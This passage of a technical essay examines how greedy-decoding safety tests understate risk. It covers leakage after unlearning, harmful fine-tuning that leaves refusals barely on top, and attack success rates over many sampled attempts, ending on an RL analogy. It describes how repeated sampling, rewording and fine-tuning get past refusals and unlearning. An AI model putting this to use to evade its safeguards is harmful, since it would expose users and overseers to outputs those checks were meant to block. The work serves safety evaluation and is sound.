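That inference is weak because ROUGE-L scores depend on wording as well as facts. Reisizadeh and colleagues give the example of an answer that names an author's genre as fantasy when it is historical fiction. The answer still scores 0.8 out of 1 because the rest of the sentence matches the reference answer. A wide spread in ROUGE-L scores may therefore come partly from differences in phrasing.

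Scholten and colleagues also sampled answers to the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench from Phi-1.5 and two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Vicuna and Mistral. On the example requests they plotted, 1,024 sampled answers were more toxic on average than the greedy answer for every model. For the full set, they reported upper bounds, which are above zero even if no sampled answer is harmful. These results do not fully support their claim that sampling retrieves most if not all of the unlearned or toxic information.

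### Leakage over many answers

Reisizadeh and colleagues used a measure, leak@k, that counts facts instead of shared words. If $S_1,\dots,S_k$ are the leak scores of $k$ independent answers to one question, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(S_1,\dots,S_k)\right]$$

When each score is 0 or 1, this is the probability that at least one of the $k$ answers leaks, so it plays the same role as ASR@N. Reisizadeh and colleagues drew 200 answers per question. If $c$ of $n$ answers leak, their estimate is

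$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

This averages over every possible choice of $k$ answers from the $n$ drawn, which gives a steadier figure than a single batch of $k$.

The TOFU experiment used a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters and 400 questions about 20 authors the model was supposed to forget. A classifier checked whether each answer implied the correct one. The table compares greedy decoding with sampling at T = 1 and top-p 1. GradDiff trains against the unwanted answers while continuing ordinary training on the rest of the data, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO that balances these two goals differently.

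| Model | Greedy | One sampled answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 34.3% | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| GradDiff | 29.5% | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 19.0% | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 9.5% | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 8.3% | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |

The control model in the last row had never seen the facts, yet it answered 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts, presumably by guessing. Only leakage above the control's rate is therefore evidence that a model remembers the facts, and BLUR-NPO leaked less than the control at every number of attempts. These results weaken Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that unlearning creates only an illusion of forgetting.

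By that standard, NPO's unlearning was incomplete. After NPO, the model exceeded the control by 3.7 points with one sampled answer and by 12.3 points with 128. Before unlearning, it exceeded the control by 11.9 and 26.4 points. NPO therefore removed about two thirds of the excess measured with one answer, but only about half of the excess measured with 128.

In the results of Reisizadeh and colleagues, the greedy and single-sample averages for NPO are almost equal. With greedy decoding, the model leaked on 19% of the questions. With sampling, it leaked an average of 62.4% of the time on those questions and 10.7% of the time on the rest. Greedy decoding therefore overstates leakage on the questions that failed and understates it on those that passed. These errors nearly cancel, as in ordinary refusal tests, so comparing the averages does not reveal the leaks on questions that passed the greedy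 test.

Top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With top-p 0.2, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly flat as the number of answers grew, even at T = 1, while with top-p 1 it rose even at T = 0.2. This follows largely from how top-p is defined, because top-p 0.2 is the same as greedy decoding wherever the most likely token has a probability of at least 20%. Temperature may still matter for products with top-p at 0.9 or 0.95.

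The second benchmark, MUSE, uses questions about BBC news articles, and the model tested was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. In one case the model was supposed to forget that a practical driving test in Northern Ireland costs £45.50. Averaged over only two leaking answers, the digit 4 had a probability of about 0.18 after the pound sign, while the final 0 had a probability of 0.86. These answers show how a leak can depend on one unlikely token, after which the rest of the leaked text becomes more likely.

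Guessing also complicates MUSE results. One question is which bus number will replace route 666 to Hel, Poland. All three unlearned models in the example gave the right number, 669, in at least one of 64 sampled answers, and so did the model that had never trained on the article.

### When an attack leaves the refusal on top

Unlearning lowers the probability of an unwanted answer until another answer is more likely. Fine-tuning can do the reverse, raising the probability of an unwanted answer until it is just below that of the refusal. Many AI companies let customers continue training a model on their own data, and in a harmful fine-tuning attack, that data includes examples of a model complying with harmful requests.

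Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, proposed a defence that the company applies before customers get access. Let $h(w)$ be the model's loss on harmful examples at weights $w$. The loss is high when the model finds harmful answers improbable, and the attack works by lowering it. *Antibody* (2026), which tests a rival defence, describes how Booster simulates one step of the attack, from $w$ to $w'$, and adds the difference

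$$h(w)-h(w')$$

to the quantity that safety training minimises. This should make the model harder to corrupt, at least for one step.

A real attack takes many steps. In the earlier prompt with a 97% chance of refusal and a 3% chance of compliance, the refusing token's logit leads by 3.48. Each step of a hypothetical attack reduces that lead by 0.03.

| Attack steps | Compliance at T = 1 | Greedy answer |
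|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | refusal |
| 1 | 3.1% | refusal |
| 50 | 12% | refusal |
| 100 | 38% | refusal |
| 120 | 53% | compliance |

A single training step changes almost nothing, so a defence based on the effect of one step has little to penalise. Tests that use greedy decoding would show no harm until step 116.

*The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports this pattern in models defended by Booster and calls it "compliant leakage". After the attack, probability moved from refusing to complying tokens but the top token stayed the same, so the models looked safe under greedy decoding and failed under sampling. The abstract doesn't give harm rates, so readers have to judge the size of the shift from related experiments.

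*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tested Booster with random sampling. The model refused every harmful prompt before the attack and half of them afterwards. This fits the leakage account but doesn't confirm it, because greedy decoding might have shown a similar fall. The results were also noisy, as two runs with identical settings of another defence kept 20% and 40% of refusals.

*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) measured the probability of refusal directly by adding up the probabilities of 22 refusal openings. In five models, harmful fine-tuning cut the total from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07. Greedy decoding would probably reveal a drop that large. The paper's defence, applied during training, kept the total at 0.34–0.77. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for writing code, the total was 0.86 originally, 0.05 after harmful fine-tuning without the defence, and 0.59 with it. If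 that 0.59 applied to every request and came entirely from one opening, greedy decoding would refuse every request, while 41% of sampled answers would begin some other way. Some of those answers might still be harmless.

### Ways to remove the leftover probability

Scholten and colleagues add a penalty on entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over next tokens:

$$H(q)=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

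The training minimises entropy on the material to be forgotten and slightly increases it on other material, so that the model's answers there stay varied. In the Lisbon example, lower entropy after light unlearning would push the probability of Madrid towards 100% and that of Lisbon towards zero. With a strong entropy penalty, the spread of ROUGE-L scores on the forgotten questions approached zero. The model's general abilities declined slightly, with a utility score falling from 0.503 to 0.492 on one split of TOFU and to 0.469 on another.

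But lowering entropy favours whichever token is already most likely. If that is still Lisbon, the entropy penalty makes Lisbon more likely, and only the unlearning loss counteracts it. This may be why Reisizadeh and colleagues found no benefit when they added the penalty to NPO. Leakage was 24.6% with one sampled answer and 76.4% with 128, slightly above NPO alone. Their model and training settings differed from those of Scholten and colleagues, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they do show that a model can give uniform answers and still leak information.

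With adaptive temperature, the software running the model averages the probability of the top token over the answer and switches to temperature 0 if the average exceeds 0.9. After entropy training, answers about forgotten material tend to exceed this threshold, while most other answers don't. The deployed model then uses greedy decoding on these sensitive topics, so a greedy test is accurate for them. But anyone who runs the model's weights independently can remove this protection by leaving out adaptive temperature.

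Another approach is to train against the leaked probability itself. *The Safety Illusion of Greedy Decoding* proposes this for the customer's fine-tuning, covering the whole course of the attack instead of one simulated step, and reports consistently less harm under sampling. For unlearning, Reisizadeh and colleagues developed RULE, which repeatedly samples answers from the current model and adds those that leak to the material to be forgotten. On TOFU, this reduced leakage to 0.1% with one answer and 4.1% with 128, without lowering the score on facts the model should keep. The gain was much smaller on MUSE, where the leak score with 128 answers was 0.68, compared with 0.94 for NPO and 0.79 for BLUR-NPO. RULE's score on retained knowledge there was also lower than NPO's, at 0.20 compared with 0.30.

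### Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

Reisizadeh and colleagues object to the entropy penalty because it makes answers more uniform regardless of their meaning. They think unlearning should remove only the sensitive content and keep the variety. Another objection to every method that works on outputs is that a model can stop giving an answer and still contain it.

There is good evidence that unlearning can leave the targeted information in the model. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained small decoders to read a model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers from which it computes its logits. The decoders could still recover much of the sensitive content across several unlearning methods, which worked mainly by keeping that content out of the output. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (Goel, Ritter and Gurevych, 2026) also found that forgotten data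 could be read from internal representations, and that models retaining more of it were more vulnerable to reconstruction attacks. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that private details remained in the logits after unlearning.

RULE's success on TOFU may be a sign of hidden knowledge. RULE's model was right 0.1% of the time, while a model that had never seen the facts was right 16.9% of the time. A student who gets every true-or-false question wrong probably knows the answers. Evasive answers could also explain the low score, but if RULE's model consistently names wrong answers, training has taught it which answers to avoid. When a question has only a few possible answers, that avoidance could reveal the right one.

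How much this matters depends on how people can access the model. If users can only sample answers through a company's service, the probability of a leak is the relevant risk, and lowering it is a real improvement. If the weights are public or customers can fine-tune them, someone may be able to recover knowledge that no longer appears in the outputs. A sampled test can show that unlearning has failed, but a good result doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, therefore uses ordinary sampling as one of several recovery tests.

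### Why the gap can be wider than in refusal tests

Ordinary safety training often makes refusal much more likely than any other answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared greedy decisions with 1,248 sampled answers per model at various temperature, top-p and top-k settings. Models with additional safety training switched from refusal to compliance at a rate of 0.2% or less. Refusals also tend to share one opening. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) found that 87 of 91 greedy refusals by a Qwen2.5 model began with "I'm sorry, but I". A forgotten fact has no such standard replacement unless the developer trains one in, so the probability removed from the right answer may spread over many wrong ones, with none much more likely than the rest.

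Leaking a name, a price or a postcode also takes only a few tokens. A harmful set of instructions takes hundreds, and the model can switch to a refusal partway through.

Developers can widen the gap by using the greedy test to decide how long to train or which method to publish, because they then select models whose most likely answers to the tested questions have only just stopped leaking. With only two possible openings, the average sampled leak rate can approach 50% while the greedy rate is zero, and it can go higher when the leak is split among several paraphrases. In the Leak@k experiments, the averages differed by only a few points, since none of the unlearned models had fully passed the greedy test. The Harry Potter model came much closer to passing, and for more than a third of its questions, roughly one in twelve sampled answers or more contained the forgotten keyword.

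## From one answer to thousands

In the unlearning tests, a fact that seldom appeared in a single answer often appeared in at least one of 128 answers. Similarly, a model that usually refuses a request can still comply when a user repeats it.

Suppose one sampled answer to a prompt is harmful with probability $h$. Then $N$ independent answers are all harmless with probability $(1-h)^N$, and the chance of at least one harmful answer is

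$$1-(1-h)^N$$

For the earlier prompt with a harm probability of 3%, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 26% with 10 answers and 95% with 100. When $h$ is small, the chance of no harmful answers, $(1-h)^N$, is close to $e^{-hN}$, so the chance of at least one is about 63% at $N=1/h$ and 95% at $N=3/h$. The answers are independent only if each attempt starts a new conversation, since a refusal that stays in the conversation changes the probabilities of the next answer.

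### Why unequal prompts behave differently

For a test with $m$ prompts, ASR@N is the average of these chances:

$$\text{ASR@}N = 1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-h_i)^N$$

ASR@1 is the ordinary harm rate. The table shows three invented tests of 100 prompts, all with an ASR@1 of 1%.

| Harm probabilities | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
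| All prompts at 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Ten prompts at 10%, the rest at 0 | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Nine prompts each at 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, the rest at 0 | 1% | 6.8% | 16% | 25% | 33% |

Putting the average of 1% into the single-prompt formula gives nearly 100% at 1,000 answers for every row, which is right only for the first. For $N$ above 1, unequal prompts always give a lower ASR@N than equal ones with the same average, because $(1-h)^N$ is convex in $h$. In the last row, each tenfold increase in $N$ adds roughly one more group of nine prompts, so the rate keeps rising slowly.

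Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found both patterns in data from repeated attacks on several models, using 159 HarmBench requests. On each request, the gap between the success rate and 100% shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The gap for the average success rate across all requests usually shrank much more slowly, roughly in proportion to $N^{-b}$ for some constant $b$.

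The most resistant prompts slow the average down. After $N$ answers, nearly every prompt with a harm probability well above $1/N$ has produced a harmful answer, and nearly every prompt with a probability well below $1/N$ has not. The share of prompts that have not yet produced a harmful answer is therefore roughly the share with a harm probability below $1/N$. If that share is proportional to $(1/N)^b$, the average follows a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the density of harm probabilities near zero behaves like $h^{b-1}$. Llama 3 8B was an exception in their data because attackers succeeded on every request within the permitted number of attempts, which left no resistant group to slow the average down.

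### Ten thousand answers to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used repeated sampling to measure how much risk an evaluation can miss when it relies on a single greedy answer. They gave 313 harmful StrongReject requests, without jailbreaks, to five open models with safety training. Each model answered every request once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at T = 1, or about 3.1 million sampled answers per model. A small fine-tuned judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

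| Model | One greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo, the judge flagged the greedy answer to one request, but it flagged at least one answer to 56 requests when each was sampled 10,000 times. The other 257 requests may still have a nonzero harm probability, because 10,000 harmless answers to a request only show that its harm probability is probably below 3 in 10,000.

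The comparison changes both the decoding and the number of answers. To separate their effects, an evaluator also needs the harm rate of a single answer at T = 1. This can be calculated from the same 10,000 samples by finding the harmful share of the answers to each request and averaging over the requests. The difference between the greedy rate and this rate is the effect of decoding, and the rest of the rise to ASR@10,000 is the effect of repetition.

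Another result from Angell and colleagues limits how large the decoding effect can be. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each of a subset of 100 requests 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests. ASR@1 can't exceed ASR@100, so a single sampled answer would have been harmful at most 11% of the time on that subset. If the subset is typical, at least 63 of the 72 points between Llama's two figures come from repetition. The same reasoning caps the single-answer rate at 5% for Phi-4 and 17% for Qwen. But the two effects can't simply be added, because repetition raises the rate only when answers are sampled. With greedy decoding, ten thousand answers per request would have left Llama's rate close to 1.6%.

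### How rankings reverse

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie under greedy decoding. Llama looks safer with 100 samples on the subset (11% against Qwen's 17%), but Qwen looks safer with 10,000 samples on the full set (63.9% against Llama's 74.0%). Angell and colleagues place the change at around 1,000 samples per request. It probably happens because Qwen has more requests with a fairly high harm probability, while Llama has more with a harm probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. Since neither model is safer at every number of attempts, evaluators need to report $N$ with any ranking.

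The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two methods against GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Their fitted distributions imply first-attempt success rates of about 27% for one method and 15% for the other. By 15 attempts the second method had overtaken the first, and at 1,000 attempts its success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the first.

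### Predicting ASR@1000 from 100 attempts

Few evaluators can afford millions of answers per model. Feng and colleagues propose a method called SABER, which estimates ASR@N for a large $N$ from a much smaller number of attempts. It assumes that harm probabilities vary across prompts according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with the density

$$f(h) \propto h^{\alpha-1}(1-h)^{\beta-1}$$

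The smaller $\alpha$ is, the more the distribution piles up near zero. Averaging $(1-h)^N$ over this distribution gives

$$1-\text{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This is the power law of Schaeffer and colleagues with $b=\alpha$.

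In practice, the evaluator makes $n$ attempts on every prompt, counts the successes, and finds the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make those counts most probable. The version that usually worked best, the anchored estimator, then starts from the observed ASR@n and uses only the fitted $\alpha$:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR@}N} = 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}$$

Suppose 100 attempts per prompt give an ASR@100 of 40%, and the fitted $\alpha$ is 0.3. For 10,000 attempts, $n/N$ is 0.01, and $0.01^{0.3}$ is about 0.25. The share of prompts with no successful attempt falls from 60% to about 15%, so the predicted ASR@10,000 is 85%. The prediction depends a good deal on $\alpha$, dropping to 76% if $\alpha$ is 0.2 and rising to 90% if it is 0.4.

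SABER uses the success counts from all the prompts to estimate how many of those with no observed successes have a small positive probability of harm. Putting each prompt's observed success rate into the single-prompt formula would underestimate the risk from these prompts, which matter most. A prompt with no successes in 100 attempts would get an estimated harm probability of zero, so the formula would predict no successes at any $N$.

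Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests, in twelve combinations of three attack methods, two models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true values, then gave the estimators a random 100 of them. The anchored estimator missed the true ASR@1000 by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple alternative. These figures are from the abstract of the latest version (February 2026). The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the twelve results average 1.66. In the largest error, SABER predicted 82.5% and the true value was 88.6%.

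The average does not show that SABER's predictions were too low in nine of the twelve cases, a more worrying error in a safety estimate than predicting too high. The Beta distribution also fitted the data acceptably in only nine cases, according to a statistical check. The main test extrapolates only tenfold, from 100 attempts to 1,000, so it is weak support for the hundredfold extrapolation in the example above.

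The anchored formula also works in reverse, to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. Starting from 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that a 95% success rate would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three cases. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Their formula implies that risk grows slowly when $\alpha$ is small, because a small $\alpha$ means many very resistant prompts, although they remark that it grows rapidly. In the worked example, reaching 95% takes about 396,000 attempts with $\alpha=0.3$ and only about 6,300 with $\alpha=0.6$.

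### Does every model fail with enough samples?

When an evaluator samples at a temperature above zero and discards no tokens, every harmful text has a nonzero probability, so any model fails if sampled enough times. One objection to ASR@N is that a high figure is therefore uninformative.

The basic version of SABER makes the same assumption. Its Beta distribution gives no prompt an attack success probability of exactly zero, so the predicted ASR@N approaches 100% as N grows, for every model and whatever the data. Because this limit follows from the method's assumption, it isn't evidence about the model.

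Real products can have prompts with a harm probability of exactly zero, for instance because top-p removes every compliant opening or because a filter always blocks the answer. Feng and colleagues allow for this with an extra parameter $\pi$, the share of unbreakable prompts:

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx (1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}N^{-\alpha}\right)$$

The rate now levels off at $1-\pi$. Suppose that in the worked example 30% of prompts are unbreakable and the others follow a power law with $\alpha=0.3$. The same ASR@100 of 40% then gives a forecast of about 62% at 10,000 attempts instead of 85%. A hundred attempts per prompt can hardly distinguish a harm probability of zero from one of 1 in 10,000, so an evaluator may need more samples to tell which forecast is right.

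Even when every prompt will eventually produce a harmful answer, the number of attempts needed varies enormously. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, attribute this variation to the safest prompts. If some prompts have a harm probability arbitrarily close to zero, the share that have not yet produced a harmful answer can shrink as slowly as a power law. If even the safest prompt has a harm probability of 1%, that share is at most about 0.004% after 1,000 attempts. In their experiments, the attack success rate grew slowly with the number of samples for ordinary requests, but prompt-injection attacks could make the growth exponential.

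The models in Angell and colleagues' experiment also differ too much for the objection to hold in practice. With 10,000 answers sampled per request, one model produced harm on 99.5% of requests and another on 17.9%. For one request to Phi-4, they estimated a harm probability of 5 in a trillion using importance sampling, which can estimate probabilities too small to measure by counting harmful answers. At that rate, it would take about 140 billion attempts to have an even chance of getting a harmful answer, or 380 years at a million attempts a day. An estimate that small could easily be wrong by a large factor, but users would not notice failures that rare.

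A better reason to be wary of a high ASR@N is that it counts all harmful answers alike. The StrongReject requests range from poisoning a neighbour's dog to disputing a card charge the customer really owes. One answer opened with a warning that making false identity documents was illegal, then gave what it called general steps. The judge scored it at 0.75, just enough to count. Severe answers may be far rarer than answers of this kind. An evaluator can check by raising the judge's threshold and recalculating ASR@N from the same samples, which gives a separate, lower curve for serious harm.

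Whether one harmful answer is enough also depends on the type of harm. A user seeking dangerous technical instructions needs only one correct answer, but has to recognise it among thousands of refusals and failed attempts, which may require expertise the user lacks. Someone producing spam or harassment needs many harmful answers, so the expected number, $Nh$, describes the danger better than the chance of getting at least one.

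### Who makes N attempts

ASR@10,000 applies to a person who repeats each request 10,000 times. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can do this, generating 3 million tokens per request at 300 tokens per answer, and no company can intervene. On a commercial service, the provider can limit the number of attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, left out commercial models partly because submitting harmful queries often led to account suspensions. If a provider reliably closes an account after 20 such requests, ASR@20 is closer to what an attacker can achieve with one account, though the attacker may open several.

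Most people ask once or twice. When $N$ different users each send one randomly chosen request from the test set, the chance that at least one of them receives a harmful answer is

$$1-(1-\bar h)^N$$

where $\bar h$ is the average harm probability. Feng and colleagues treat this as a separate case from repeated attempts on one request. All three tests in the first table have the same $\bar h$ of 1%, so a thousand users would receive about ten harmful answers under any of them, even though ASR@1000 runs from 10% to 100%. ASR@1 is the figure that matters for the total amount of harm in ordinary traffic. ASR@N matters for what a persistent individual can obtain.

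When a model has many users, even a very unlikely harmful answer can occur regularly. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That produces one harmful answer a day on average, with a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

Persistent users also tend to rephrase their requests, which can matter more than repeating them. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, an xAI model, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, without attempting a jailbreak. They then sampled 100 answers to the rewording with the highest estimated harm probability. On the subset of 100 requests, the share with a harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen. These figures overstate what a real user would achieve in 100 attempts, because the user wouldn't know in advance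 which wording to pick. They still suggest that ASR@N for one fixed wording can understate the risk when a user varies the wording.

### False alarms accumulate

Judges make mistakes, and repeated sampling gives them more opportunities. If a judge misses a share $m$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the probability that it flags one answer is

$$h' = (1-m)h + f(1-h)$$

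If a judge misses half of the harmful answers, the evaluator has to sample about twice as many answers to have the same chance of finding one. False alarms are a bigger problem, because even a prompt with a harm probability of zero has a measured probability of $f$ and will count as a failure after enough samples. The next table gives the chance of at least one false alarm on such a prompt, assuming that the judge's errors are independent.

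| False-alarm rate per harmless answer | 100 answers | 1,000 answers | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

A judge that correctly labels 99.9% of harmless answers would still have a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one answer in 1,000, and so reporting a perfectly safe prompt as broken.

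Published checks often find much higher error rates. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, the automated judge flagged 43 of the 314 answers that human annotators rated safe, or 13.7%. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 3.7%, but this divides 10 errors by all 270 answers checked. The study's other figures imply that only about 76 of those answers were harmless, which puts the rate among harmless answers near 13%.

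Using 13% in the formula for every test would be wrong, because both samples contained many answers that were hard to classify. Flat refusals are easy to classify. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, the judge flagged none of the 10,000 answers for 82% of the requests given to Olmo, so it must almost never mistake that model's refusals for help.

If the judge wrongly flagged only about 1 in 50,000 harmless answers, with the errors spread evenly over the requests, those errors would account for Olmo's entire 17.9%. The same error rate would explain at most 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 points, so the large difference between the two models is probably real unless Llama's harmless answers are harder to judge. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges are fallible, but they report no human check of the flagged answers.

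*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a reason to check a judge's flags against human labels. Its human labellers rated 6,642 answers that a fine-tuned StrongReject judge had flagged as harmful, mostly from attacks on four open models. The paper's counts and percentages for the result contradict each other, but both imply that at least 22% of the flagged answers were harmless, even though the labellers counted partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work as harmful. The share of false flags may well be smaller in Angell and colleagues' experiment, because they used a threshold of 0.75 rather than 0.5, and plain requests don't distort a model's text in the ways that attacks can.

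*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. This is reasonable when each prompt has one flagged answer. But if a prompt has five, and each independently has a 50% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 97%, so halving the success rate would make it much too low. The errors may not be independent, though. A judge that wrongly flags one answer to a prompt may wrongly flag similar answers for the same reason, and then five flags provide little more evidence than one. The paper's advice to collect several flagged answers per prompt therefore helps only to the extent that the judge's errors are independent.

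The choice of judge also affects predictions for large $N$. Across the six combinations of attack and model in Feng and colleagues' experiment, the two judges' ASR@1000 values differed by 4.1 points on average, more than twice SABER's mean error. In the case with the largest difference, ASR@1000 was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. SABER can accurately predict ASR@1000 as measured with a given judge, but the prediction includes that judge's mistakes.

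Checking answers by hand takes little work compared with sampling them. To verify Olmo's result, a person would need to read one flagged answer for each of 56 requests, and more only where the first was harmless.

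## On-policy and off-policy value in reinforcement learning

A harm rate describes one policy, including its random choices. Reinforcement learning researchers faced a simpler version of this issue with agents that act partly at random. The value of an action depends on what the agent does next, so an estimate must either include the agent's later random moves, as the Sarsa algorithm does, or leave them out, as Q-learning does. The two algorithms can rate different actions as best in the same situation, much as greedy and sampled tests can rank the same models differently.

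### How Sarsa and Q-learning value an action

An agent in state $s$ takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a new state $s'$. The value of the action, written $Q(s,a)$, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards. The same action can have a high value under one policy and a low value under another.

The agent has to estimate these values from experience, and it can't learn about actions it never tries. A common solution is to make it act at random some of the time. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ it takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability $\varepsilon$, the exploration rate, it chooses uniformly at random from all the actions, including that one. If there are four possible actions and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate 92.5% of the time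 and each of the others 2.5% of the time.

Both algorithms adjust their estimate after every move. Sarsa takes its name from the sequence $s, a, r, s', a'$, where $a'$ is the agent's next action. Its rule is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

and the rule for Q-learning is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a)\right]$$

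The step size $\alpha$ controls how far each experience moves the estimate. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.

Sarsa updates its estimates using the value of the action the agent takes next, even if that action is random. It is therefore an on-policy method, which estimates the value of the policy that is acting. Q-learning uses the highest value available in the new state, whatever the agent does there. It is off-policy because it learns from an agent that explores but estimates the value of a policy that doesn't.

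### Walking beside a cliff

Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, shows how much the distinction matters. The agent moves on a grid of four rows and twelve columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between the two corners are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that a step into the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The exploration rate is 0.1, and rewards are not discounted.

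The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, while a route along the top row takes 17. The edge route is better for an agent that never makes a random move.

Consider a square on the edge, eight moves from the goal. If the agent makes no random moves afterwards, a step to the right is worth −8 in total, a step up or back −10, and a step down −113, which is the penalty of 100 plus 13 moves from the start. Q-learning values the square at −8. Sarsa's estimate reflects how often the agent makes each move:

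$$0.925(-8) + 2 \times 0.025(-10) + 0.025(-113) \approx -10.7$$

The real figure is lower still, because the squares further along the edge carry the same risk.

Over the ten squares beside the cliff, the chance of a fall is $1-0.975^{10}$, or about 22%. An agent that falls has to start again and may fall again, so it falls about 0.29 times on average before reaching the goal. It loses about 29 points on average from these falls, compared with 4 from taking the longer route. On the top row, a random step usually adds only a move or two, because the cliff is three steps down.

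Sarsa learns the longer route. Q-learning learns the route along the edge and earns less reward while exploring, because it sometimes falls. If the exploration rate gradually drops to zero, both algorithms end up taking the edge route. By the same rough arithmetic, the edge route earns more reward than the top row only when the exploration rate is below about 1.6%.

Suppose an evaluator compares the two trained agents with random moves switched off. The Q-learning agent finishes in 13 moves and the Sarsa agent in 17, so Q-learning looks better. With 10% random moves, the order reverses because the Q-learning agent repeatedly falls off the cliff. An evaluator who ran only the first test would miss this and choose the Q-learning agent.

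### Whisky and gold

The exploration rate is fixed in cliff walking, but the agent can change it in one environment from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). The agent earns 50 points for reaching a piece of gold, which ends the episode, and loses 1 point per move. On the way, it can earn 5 points by drinking a flask of whisky, which raises its exploration rate to 0.9.

A drunk agent makes its chosen move 32.5% of the time and each of the other three 22.5% of the time. Away from the walls, it gets one square closer to the gold every ten moves on average. Five wasted moves cancel the reward for drinking.

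Q-learning misses this loss because it estimates the value of the drunk state from the best next move, which is still to go straight to the gold. The whisky therefore looks like a gain of 5 points with no downside. Sarsa's estimate includes the wandering that follows.

Leike and colleagues tested this with Rainbow, a neural-network agent that normally learns by a version of Q-learning. Rainbow drank the whisky and earned less, while the same agent with Sarsa's update rule learned to avoid it. They had switched off Rainbow's standard multi-step updates, which use several consecutive rewards at a time. With three-step updates, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky because each update included rewards from moves it had actually made while drunk. The difference between the two algorithms therefore shrinks as updates include more rewards from the agent's actual moves.

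The whisky changes how the agent's estimates turn into moves, but not what the agent has learned about the grid. A higher temperature similarly changes how a language model's logits turn into text.

### When the executed action differs from the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied the general case, in which something such as a supervisor, a damaged motor or added noise can change the action an agent's policy selects. They write $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ for the probability that the agent actually performs action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$.

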